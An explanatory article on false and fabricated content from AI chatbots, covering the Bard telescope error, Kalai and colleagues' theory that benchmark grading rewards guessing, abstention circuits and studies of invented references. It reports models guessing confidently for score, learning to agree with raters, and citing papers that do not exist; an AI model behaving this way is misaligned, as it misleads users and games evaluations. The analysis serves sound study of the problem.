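# False, fabricated and deceptive content from AI chatbots

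## What a chatbot does and the kinds of false content it can produce

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Nearly all chatbots today run on a language model, a program that learns from a very large amount of text to assign a probability to each possible continuation of a text. People use chatbots to look up facts, draft letters, write software and pass the time. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports that the company, which makes ChatGPT, has 1.2 billion weekly users.

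Chatbots also make false statements. The model invents some of them, repeats others from the web, and writes others because a user asked for a convincing falsehood. People tend to use a single word for all of them, such as "hallucination", "misinformation" or "lie", although their causes and remedies differ. Better search results do little about a date of birth that the model made up, and a model that has learned not to guess may still write propaganda on request.

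### How an answer comes about

In pretraining, before anyone uses the chatbot, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next word in a huge body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned, to improve the predictions. PaLM, a research model from 2022, had 540 billion parameters, according to a Google explainer. Nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model gets examples of fluent language and has to approximate the overall pattern. The research paper behind that explanation, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), adds that the text "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". Pretraining can therefore lead to falsehoods in two ways. The model can learn a false claim that many people have written down, or fail to learn a fact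 that rarely appears in the text, such as a private person's birthday.

A pretrained model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they show it example answers, collect ratings of its replies and set it scored tasks. Much of this work aims to reduce false statements, and Kalai and colleagues cite several post-training methods that do. But scores and ratings can also encourage false statements. If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", the model can score higher by guessing. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

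The system prompt comes next. It contains standing instructions from the operator, whoever offers the chatbot to the public, and the software places it before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It may set a tone, give today's date or rule out certain topics. If a shop's system prompt contains last year's refund policy, the chatbot will give customers that outdated policy. An operator can also ask for slanted answers on a political subject by adding a sentence to the system prompt.

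Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means searching for web pages or documents and giving their text to the model along with the question. Retrieval supplies facts more recent than the training text, along with any errors in the pages. The model can also misstate what a correct page says.

Only now does the model write. It computes a probability for each possible next word (strictly, for each next token, which may be a word or a piece of one). The software picks a word and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

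P(answer | prompt) = P(word 1 | prompt) × P(word 2 | prompt, word 1) × P(word 3 | prompt, words 1 and 2) × …

The software does not have to pick the most likely word each time. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, the post that opened Google's chatbot Bard to the public, Hsiao and Collins (2023) explained that always doing so would produce uncreative answers, so Google allowed "some flexibility".

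In an invented example, a user asks which telescope took the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, and the model assigns probabilities of 60 percent to the Very Large Telescope, which is right, 25 percent to Hubble and 15 percent to Webb. If the software samples in proportion to these probabilities, about 15 users in 100 will read that it was Webb, in a sentence as fluent as the correct one. Because the model continues from that word, the next sentences may well add detail that supports the wrong answer. Always choosing the most probable word would give the right answer here, but when the most probable word is wrong, it would repeat the error every time.

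Kalai and colleagues asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date on each of three attempts (3 July, 15 June and 1 January). All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

### From Tay to Gemini

Earlier chatbots worked differently. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and sexist messages. *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2016) reported that Microsoft built Tay from public data and material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Microsoft did not say which AI techniques it used.

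The best evidence of how Tay worked therefore comes from XiaoIce, a related chatbot that Microsoft had launched in China in 2014. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) describe a system that matched the user's message to a similar one in a store of past conversations and reused the reply. It also wrote new replies with a recurrent neural network, an older design for processing text in sequence. Microsoft tuned XiaoIce for long conversations and measured success in turns per session, which averaged 23. It is uncertain how much of this design Tay shared. Tay cannot have used the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, because Google's researchers published it only in 2017.

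Tay also adapted to its users as it ran. Microsoft advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and Tay kept records of conversations to tailor its replies. A conversation with a current chatbot generally doesn't change the model's parameters, although some products keep notes on a user and the developer may later train on the logs. Changing a current model's output for all users usually takes a new round of training, a new system prompt or new pages for it to retrieve.

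ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bard at first ran on a light version of a language model called LaMDA. Google later moved it to newer models and renamed it Gemini.

### Sorting the kinds

Three questions distinguish most kinds of false content: where the content came from, whether the model shows signs of having the correct information, and whether any person intends to deceive. The table gives the main terms and the question each one depends on.

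| Term | Meaning | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A specific, plausible and false statement that the model made up | Origin |
| Repeated falsehood | A false claim already in circulation that the chatbot took from its training text or from a page it searched | Origin |
| Lie | A statement the speaker takes to be false, made so that the hearer will accept it as true | Knowledge, and the aim of the statement |
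| Bullshit | In the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech produced without concern for whether it is true | Indifference to what is known |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content that someone passes on without intent to deceive | A person's intent |
| Disinformation | False or misleading content that a person or organisation spreads in order to deceive | A person's intent |
| Learned prejudice | Hostile, demeaning or unequal treatment of groups of people that a system picked up from its data or its users | None of the three, since the content need not be false |

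Fabrications are usually called "hallucinations", but writers also use the word more broadly. OpenAI defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements from a language model, which includes common myths that the model repeats. Another common definition, which Kalai and colleagues also mention, covers any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Researchers also distinguish errors that contradict the user's prompt from errors about the outside world. DeepSeek-V3 made the first kind of error when it was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, even though the prompt contained the word.

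Fabrications tend to look plausible. In Google's own announcement, Hsiao and Collins printed a list of house plants in which Bard gave the ZZ plant the scientific name *Zamioculcas zamioculcas* instead of *Zamioculcas zamiifolia*. The wrong name follows the same pattern as real names like *Gorilla gorilla*, so a reader who didn't look it up would have no reason to doubt it. Bard probably invented the name, though it could have come from a web page with the same mistake. Asking again is a rough way to tell an invention from a repeated error, because invented details often change between attempts, while a popular myth tends to come back the same. However, a model can also repeat its own invention.

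In practice, saying that a model "knew better" means having evidence that the correct answer was available to it. For instance, the model may give that answer when the question is worded differently, or its internal activity may differ when it is about to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's answers about its own certainty and its internal activity both helped predict whether a statement was accurate. Without such evidence there is no case for calling a false answer a lie, and whether the evidence is enough is disputed.

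The chatbot XiaoIce provides a fair example of bullshit. When a user told it that a woman had turned him down, it replied, "What a coincidence! Someone also refused me today". No one had refused XiaoIce anything. It was meant to keep people company and keep the conversation going, and the reply served that purpose whether or not it was true.

Intent belongs to people, and the same false text may or may not be disinformation depending on why someone uses it. In April 2023 Fortune (2023) reported that Bard, when prompted, had written that only vaccinated people had ever fallen ill with covid. Someone who posts that paragraph to frighten people off vaccines is spreading disinformation, but a tester who requests it to check Bard's safeguards and then reports the result isn't deceiving anyone.

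The categories of false content overlap. A fabrication becomes misinformation once a person believes it and passes it on. 9to5Google (March 2023) complained about a news post that gave a launch date for Google's Pixel 7a phone based only on screenshots of someone else's chat with Bard. Bard had no access to Google's internal documents, so the date could have been a rumour from the web or a guess, but the news post made it look like reporting.

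Learned prejudice is a separate problem from false content, because a chatbot can insult someone or refuse to help them without saying anything false. Hsiao and Collins also listed stereotypes from the training data and confident falsehood as separate faults of language models. A single sentence can have both faults, such as a made-up crime statistic about an ethnic group.

### Bard and the James Webb Space Telescope

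Bard's first famous error shows how hard this sorting can be. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, the post announcing Bard, Google's chief executive Pichai (2023) suggested using it to explain discoveries from NASA's James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old. Google also posted a short animation on Twitter in which a user asks Bard to help with this. One of Bard's answers, quoted in *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023), credited Webb with the "very first pictures" of a planet beyond the solar system.

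The claim is wrong by about seventeen years. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture, which shows the planet 2M1207 b. NASA's *2M1207 b* (2010) dates the image to 2004 and the confirmation that the object is a planet to 2005. Webb launched in 2021.

The news agency Reuters caught the mistake on 8 February, hours before Google presented Bard at an event in Paris. By then, users had viewed the advertisement more than 880,000 times, according to *Google AI chatbot Bard offers inaccurate information in company ad* (Coulter, 2023). Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 9 percent that day, and the company lost $100 billion in market value. Reuters' *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023) attributes the fall to the error, a disappointing event in Paris, and worry that Google was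 losing ground to Microsoft, which had shown a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT functions the day before. Retellings often attribute the whole loss to Bard's one sentence about a telescope, but it is impossible to tell from the share price how much each factor contributed.

The obvious guess is that this falsehood was a fabrication. "Webb", "first" and "pictures" must have often appeared close together in writing about the new telescope, and a model that picks likely words could join them into a false sentence on its own.

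But a very similar claim, also in circulation, was true. In September 2022, NASA (2022) announced Webb's first direct image of a planet outside the solar system. It noted that Hubble had already photographed such planets and that the Very Large Telescope had already taken images of this one, HIP 65426 b. Headlines were less exact. A hurried reader could easily take Kelvey's (2022) headline, "Nasa reveals first ever image of planet outside our solar system taken by Webb ...", for Bard's claim, although Kelvey wrote in the article that Webb's images were not the first.

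IFLScience suspected that Bard had muddled news headlines of this sort. That is plausible, and Pichai wrote that Bard "draws on information from the web", but the resemblance is the only evidence. If Bard copied the false claim from a page that made it outright, the error was a repeated falsehood. If Bard had only true pages to draw on and dropped the word that made them true, it produced the falsehood itself. Deciding between these would require a record of any pages Bard fetched, a search of its training text and many repeat runs, but the advertisement shows only one answer.

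The animation also reveals little about whether the model had the right answer available. To find out, someone would have had to ask that same version of Bard which telescope first photographed a distant planet. Gizmodo captioned the animation "two truths and a lie", after the party game, but a lie in the strict sense requires a speaker who believes the statement is false, and nothing in the animation indicates such a belief.

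There is no sign that anyone at Google meant to mislead the public about exoplanets, and the company had good reason not to. But Google was spreading misinformation when it published the answer as an advertisement, regardless of where Bard got the sentence. Chris Harrison, an astronomer at Newcastle University, replied to Google's tweet by asking why the company had not checked the example before sharing it.

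## Why language models fabricate

Bard's telescope error may have come from a web page, but a chatbot would make things up even if its developer had trained it only on true text. The most influential explanation, by Adam Kalai and several co-authors, is that pretraining leads a model to fill gaps in its knowledge with plausible inventions, and the tests that developers use to compare models then reward it for guessing. The first part rests on mathematical proof. The second is an argument about incentives, and experiments so far support only some of it.

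### Facts that follow no pattern

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A model that predicts text well should treat such sentences as likely, because people write many of them. But if the model writes one and fills in a name, a dish and a day, the sentence will almost certainly be false. Predicting text well is therefore a different goal from writing truthfully, and pretraining aims only at prediction.

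Kalai and Vempala call facts of this kind arbitrary, because nobody can work them out from other facts. Systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follow from rules that a model can learn, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. OpenAI's post on the subject makes the same distinction using pet photos. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no amount of training will let it work out a pet's birthday from a photo.

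The argument also depends on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala adapt this idea to writing. Roughly, a model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability are, on average, about that common in real text.

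The next step is to estimate how many facts the training text left out. A method that goes back to Alan Turing does this by counting the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose a collection of 1,000 reports about people's lunches contains 500 that appear only once. If someone removes one report at random, half the time the remaining collection will contain no copy of it. The next report from the same source will therefore be new about half the time.

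A calibrated model has to give these unseen lunches about as much probability as they have in reality, which is one half. However, it can't tell which of the unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of that probability ends up on falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99 percent over the choice of training text:

fabrication rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible fabrications) − 7/√n

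Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are usually tiny because there are many ways to be wrong and training sets are large. A well-calibrated model would therefore make up about half of its statements about lunches.

Facts that appear only once in the training data matter to this result because they indicate how many other facts never appear there. The result does not imply that models fabricate the facts that appear once, which a model may have memorised.

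The proof assumes that all the training text is true, each document contains at most one fact, and the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes that, given the training text, every unseen statement is about equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala expect models to fabricate more under real conditions, since real text contains errors and real prompts can differ from anything in training. They also show that the bound can't be much higher, because a nearly calibrated model need not fabricate more often than the share of facts seen only once in training.

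### Writing is at least as hard as checking

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reach a more general bound. Their article in *Nature* is the final version of OpenAI's 2025 paper, and it compares writing with an easier task, namely sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. They imagine a test in which half the items are true statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives the statement a probability above a certain cutoff, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem connects the model's score on the test to the errors it makes when it writes:

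err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the number of statements in each set, and the cutoff for accepting a statement is 1/|E|.
- err is the model's error rate, the probability that a statement it writes belongs to E.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model sorts wrongly. The letters stand for "is it valid".
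- δ (delta) is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total probability of those statements in real text.

To illustrate the formula, suppose people write equally often about 1,000 individuals, but the training text happens to include the birthdays of only 800. The model has learned these 800, and for each of the other 200 people it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Ignoring leap years, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V| is 1,000, |E| is 364,000 and the cutoff is 1/364,000.

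The model gives each birthday it has learned a probability of 1/1,000, far above the cutoff. For a person it knows nothing about, each date gets 1/1,000 × 1/365, or 1/365,000, which is just below. The model therefore accepts the 800 birthdays it has learned and rejects everything else. Its only mistakes are the 200 true birthdays it rejects. They make up a fifth of the true items and a tenth of the whole test, so err_iiv is 10 percent. The accepted statements have a total probability of 80 percent both in the model and in real text, so δ is zero. The bound is then:

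err ≥ 2 × 10% − 0.27% − 0 = 19.7%

The actual error rate is slightly higher, at 19.9 percent. The model writes about someone it doesn't know 20 percent of the time, and in those cases it picks the right date once in 365 tries.

The factor of two comes from the design of the test, in which only half the items are true. The proof treats statements above and below the cutoff separately. Each error above the cutoff makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, at least twice as much. Below the cutoff, the model's mistakes on the test are true statements that it rejects, and these are twice as common in real text as in the test. The total probability the model gives to statements below the cutoff must be within δ of their share of real text. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, because each gets at most 1/|E|, and the rest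 must go to errors.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave its accepted statements too much or too little total probability, it could predict the training text better by scaling all their probabilities by the same factor. Training that works well will make such a simple improvement.

Kalai and colleagues then return to the once-seen facts, this time allowing for prompts and for "I don't know" as a valid reply. For arbitrary facts they prove, again with a probability of at least 99 percent:

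err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, sr is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, N is the number of examples, and |E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which for birthdays is 364. If 20 percent of the examples are birthdays that appear only once and N is a billion, the two correction terms are about half a percentage point each, and a calibrated model must be wrong at least 19 percent of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 90 percent and the bound is useless. For country capitals, which appear repeatedly in the training text, sr is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

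### What the bounds do not cover

A model can escape these bounds by abstaining. If the model in the birthday example says "I don't know" about the 200 people it has no information on, it makes no errors. But real text in the example always gives a date, so the model is miscalibrated. δ rises to 20 percent and the bound drops below zero. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" also makes no errors. OpenAI's 2025 paper describes a somewhat more useful system, which answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise abstains.

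OpenAI therefore rejects the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, which seems to contradict OpenAI's position. But Xu and colleagues count any output that differs from the true answer as a hallucination, presumably including "I don't know", so both claims can be true.

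The bounds apply to pretrained models, but people mostly use models that have gone through post-training. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model learns from scores. Kalai and Vempala expected this, since a model that stops fabricating arbitrary facts has to give up some calibration. The theorems explain where fabrication starts, but they don't give a minimum fabrication rate for ChatGPT or any other finished chatbot.

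The theory has more trouble explaining invented references, for which chatbots are notorious. A real publication usually appears in many places, such as its author's website, library catalogues and other papers' reference lists. Few references should appear only once in the training data, so the bound gives no reason to expect many invented ones. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the cause is the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

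"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" to the model receiving text as tokens rather than single letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spells the word letter by letter and gets the answer right. In an older example, a model that sees only the previous two words can't know whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". If the two cases are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it has read.

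Two theory papers from 2026 extend the original argument. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid fabrication by being badly calibrated. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training text. Under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model that innovates will almost certainly fabricate, whether or not it is calibrated. More data alone would not solve the problem either, because Das and Srivastava's bound does not depend on the amount of training text. One version of the 2024 bound became weaker as the text grew, which had left some hope that a large enough collection would be a solution.

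Their framework counts a statement as a fact only if the source of the training text could have produced it. For a model trained on Wikipedia, everything missing from Wikipedia would count as false, including a new scientific discovery. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the training text makes some unseen statements more plausible than others, and that each of these more plausible statements has a probability between α and β of being true. The ratio of discoveries to fabrications among them then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If each has an even chance of being true, the model makes one false statement for every discovery.

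Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the idea on materials science and gene regulation. They trained models from two open-weight families, whose parameters anyone can download, on collections with different shares of once-seen facts. They checked the models' proposals against results that appeared after the models' original training data ended. The models trained on more once-seen facts made more correct predictions. A developer who stops a model from ever going beyond its training text would therefore lose useful scientific predictions. Guessing a person's birthday has no such benefit, because the guess is almost certain to be wrong.

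### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" when it did not learn the answer in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that is only 1 percent sure of an answer can expect 0.01 points from guessing and zero from abstaining, so any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. Developers consult these scores when choosing training data, training methods and which version of a model to release.

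Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. An "I don't know" might earn only 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors could earn 5 or 6. Some evaluators explicitly ask for guesses. In Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a test of short factual questions, each question comes with a note describing it as "a guessing game, not a test".

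The remedy they propose is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. The instructions set a confidence threshold t and tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect this score from answering:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

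The result is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so the best strategy is to follow the instruction. A wrong answer loses 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when t is 0.75, and 9 points when t is 0.9. The 2025 paper prints 2 points for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.

OpenAI's post compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, an earlier version of the same test. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent of the questions correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and abstained on 52 percent. The older o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and abstained on 1 percent. The table shows what the two models would score per 100 questions under each rule.

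| Grading rule | Cost of a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Threshold 0.75 | 3 | −56 | −201 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 9 | −212 | −651 |

On plain accuracy, o4-mini is slightly ahead, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Any threshold above about 4 percent reverses the order. Under the stricter rules, however, both models score below zero, which is worse than a program that abstained on every question. These figures apply penalties to answers that the models gave without knowing about any penalty, and the models might have answered differently if they had known.

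Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, with and without an instruction to always make a best guess. Without the instruction, o4-mini, the older model, again led, answering 20.6 percent of questions correctly against 16.0 percent for GPT-5-mini. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and took the lead, with 21.8 percent against 20.2. The older model's advantage had come from its greater readiness to guess. GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers rose from 20.8 to 76.7 percent when it was told to guess.

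They also tested whether grading might discourage developers from using a method that reduces fabrication. The method has a model answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagree. They tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. When graded only on the share of correct answers, every model scored lower with the method, and GPT-5 fell from 49 to 42 percent. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for errors, every model scored higher with the method, and GPT-5's average rose from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question. A developer who cares only about the share of correct answers would therefore have a reason not to use the method, even though it reduces fabrication.

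### Objections and tests

None of this proves that grading causes the fabrications people see. The two OpenAI models differ in many ways besides their readiness to abstain, and the experiment with four models shows only how a rule would rank finished systems. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but don't separate the two in an experiment.

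Post-training also depends on raters' preferences, not just benchmark scores. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared small open models from four families before and after training on such preferences. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy grew by 9.3 percentage points. This supports the idea that post-training makes models overconfident, but the likely cause here is learning from preferred replies, which a new scoring rule for benchmarks might not change.

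A language model only computes the next token, but training can still affect whether it answers. "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and training can make it more or less likely than a date. OpenAI's two models abstained on 52 percent and 1 percent of the same questions. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) nevertheless rejects the explanation from incentives. It argues that a model that only computes the next token never chooses between answering and withholding an answer, and wrongly concludes that rewards can change the style of its output but can't stop it from generating.

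A more serious problem is that models often fail to follow a threshold even when the question states one. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero without the added method, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

Other tests have produced similar or weaker results. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering almost every question on three benchmarks, even when penalties were so high that they should have abstained on most. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), stated penalties made no difference on a medical exam but had some effect on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o abstained on about 21 percent of the GPQA questions when a wrong answer carried a 100-point penalty. Question difficulty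 seems to have mattered, since models abstained more on a test where they were more often wrong.

Moon's experiment comes closest to showing what goes wrong. He tested twelve versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions at different thresholds. In some prompts he added a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain". At a threshold of 0.75, this line raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less often at the higher threshold, when under the rule they should have abstained more often.

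One possible explanation is that these models had no good estimate of their own chances of being right. Moon tested this by giving each model a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold for answering, then asking whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. They were small models, and larger ones may well do better, but an increase in abstention doesn't show that a model is following the threshold.

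Supporters of the proposal could reply that developers haven't trained these models on stated thresholds, so there is no reason to expect the models to respond to them. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a preliminary attempt at such training, which put a random threshold into each question and rewarded the model by the matching rule. The model's hallucination rate fell during training, but its refusal rate still didn't depend on the threshold. Other training methods have had more success in getting models to abstain. Grading on accuracy alone still rewards guessing, but it is doubtful how much a new scoring rule in the test instructions would change a model's behaviour.

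### Inside the network

Researchers can also study fabrication by examining how a model computes its answer. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published work on features, patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to recognisable concepts. *Why AI models hallucinate*, a secondary account, reports that the researchers found a circuit that makes the model say by default that it can't answer. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this circuit, so the model answers questions about people it recognises and declines questions about those it doesn't.

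This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar enough to switch off the default refusal but the model has learned little else about the person. The model then makes up a plausible answer. This would fit the invented references, which often pair a well-known researcher's name with the title of a paper he or she never wrote. It would also mean that recognising a name and having the requested fact are separate inside the model.

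*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied the decision to answer or abstain more broadly, in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The study used 1,000 items from each of three collections that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. One includes questions with no definite answer, another has questions about passages that may not contain the answer, and the third has questions that require several pieces of evidence, one of which may be missing.

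For each question, researchers measured a margin just before the model wrote its first token. The margin is the model's highest score for a token that begins an answer minus its highest score for one that begins an abstention. In 97.6 percent of cases, the model answered if the margin was positive and abstained if it was negative.

The margin also helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a randomly chosen pair with one of each, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent by chance. But the margin was positive for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, meaning the model was about to answer when it should have declined. This figure ranged from 11 percent for a Qwen model to 41 percent for a Gemma model.

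To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every attention head, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and to every MLP sublayer, which processes each position by itself. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then repeated the tuning twice, once with pressure to open all the gates and once with pressure to close them. They defined the circuit as the parts whose gates resisted this pressure, a median of 5.2 percent of the parts they examined.

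The parts of the network that favour answering tended to come earlier than those that favour abstaining. Between 60 and 70 percent of the way through, the parts favouring answering outnumbered those favouring abstaining by more than two to one in every model. The later push towards abstaining was often too weak to reverse the decision to answer.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this account by amplifying or removing the parts. Amplifying the abstaining parts up to threefold reduced the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6 to 19.7 percent, but raised the rate of needless abstentions from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. Even a thousandfold increase did not eliminate the unsupported answers. Amplifying the answering parts tenfold, by contrast, almost eliminated needless abstentions. The account fits less well with the finding that removing the answering parts made the models answer more often,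 apparently because these parts also help distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

The strongest evidence that the circuit contains usable information comes from a small additional network that Nguyen and colleagues trained to decide, based on the circuit's activity, whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 69.2 percent for the model's own margin and about 69 percent for a similar network that used the same number of randomly chosen parts outside the circuit. The added network also cut needless abstentions from 32.0 to 12.7 percent, so it did not gain its accuracy by abstaining more. On two collections of questions not used in training, its advantage over the margin averaged 6.9 percentage points.

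These findings weaken the claim that a model has no alternative to answering, because the tokens that begin an answer and those that begin an abstention compete before the model writes anything. They also fit the argument from grading, since a model trained to guess might well develop a strong tendency to answer and only a weak ability to suppress it. But Nguyen and colleagues did not vary how the models were graded, so they can't say what caused the imbalance. They also did not study wrong answers to questions that do have an answer, such as Kalai's birthday, so it is still unknown whether the same circuit is involved when a model makes up a date for it.

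## How often chatbots fabricate

To measure how often chatbots make things up, researchers need a reliable way to tell inventions from facts. This is easiest with references, because a cited paper or court ruling either exists or does not.

### Invented references

In a well-known early test, Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024) used 11 published systematic reviews about the shoulder's rotator cuff. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question that meet stated criteria. The researchers gave each review's criteria to Bard, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, asked for matching studies, and compared the replies with the review's references. They counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong.

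By this rule, Bard invented 95 of its 104 references, or 91.4 percent. GPT-3.5 invented 39.6 percent and GPT-4 28.6 percent. Many of the other references were also of little use. Only 16 of GPT-4's 119 references were among the studies the human reviewers had chosen, and none of Bard's were.

All three models are now long out of date. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it in full, without web search. They searched four bibliographic indexes for each title the models gave and checked near matches by hand. They counted a reference as fabricated only if they found no paper with that title.

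Of 24,518 responses, 55.4 percent were fabricated. This average depends heavily on which models were tested, since the rates ranged from 10.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4 percent for Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3 percent.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest overall fabrication rate partly because it declined to answer 52.1 percent of the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3 percent were fabricated, compared with 13.0 percent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost always answered.

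A reference can name a real paper but list the wrong authors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each named a real paper with a working identifier about 77 percent of the time. Opus 4.6 gave the correct authors for 78.7 percent of these papers, and Sonnet 4.5 for 28.7 percent. Models typically got the first author right and made up the rest. That mistake would not be counted in this study's fabrication rate or under the 2024 rule.

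The study also provides some evidence that the models generally invent false references rather than repeat fabrications from published papers. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself a published fabrication. If the models had been repeating such fabrications, they would probably have reproduced these, but they rarely did and generally made up different ones.

The 2026 models' higher rate (35.3 percent, against 28.6 percent for GPT-4 in 2024) doesn't mean that models have become worse, because the two studies set different tasks and counted differently. GPT-4 could list any suitable study on shoulder injuries, which is easier than the newer study's task of finding a source for a particular sentence. Within the newer study, the 2026 models did better than the group as a whole.

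### Tests of factual knowledge

To test chatbots on facts other than references, researchers use closed-book tests, in which a model answers short factual questions without searching for the answers. A grader marks each reply as right, wrong or not attempted. A single percentage can't describe the result, because a model can reduce its wrong answers either by answering more questions correctly or by attempting fewer.

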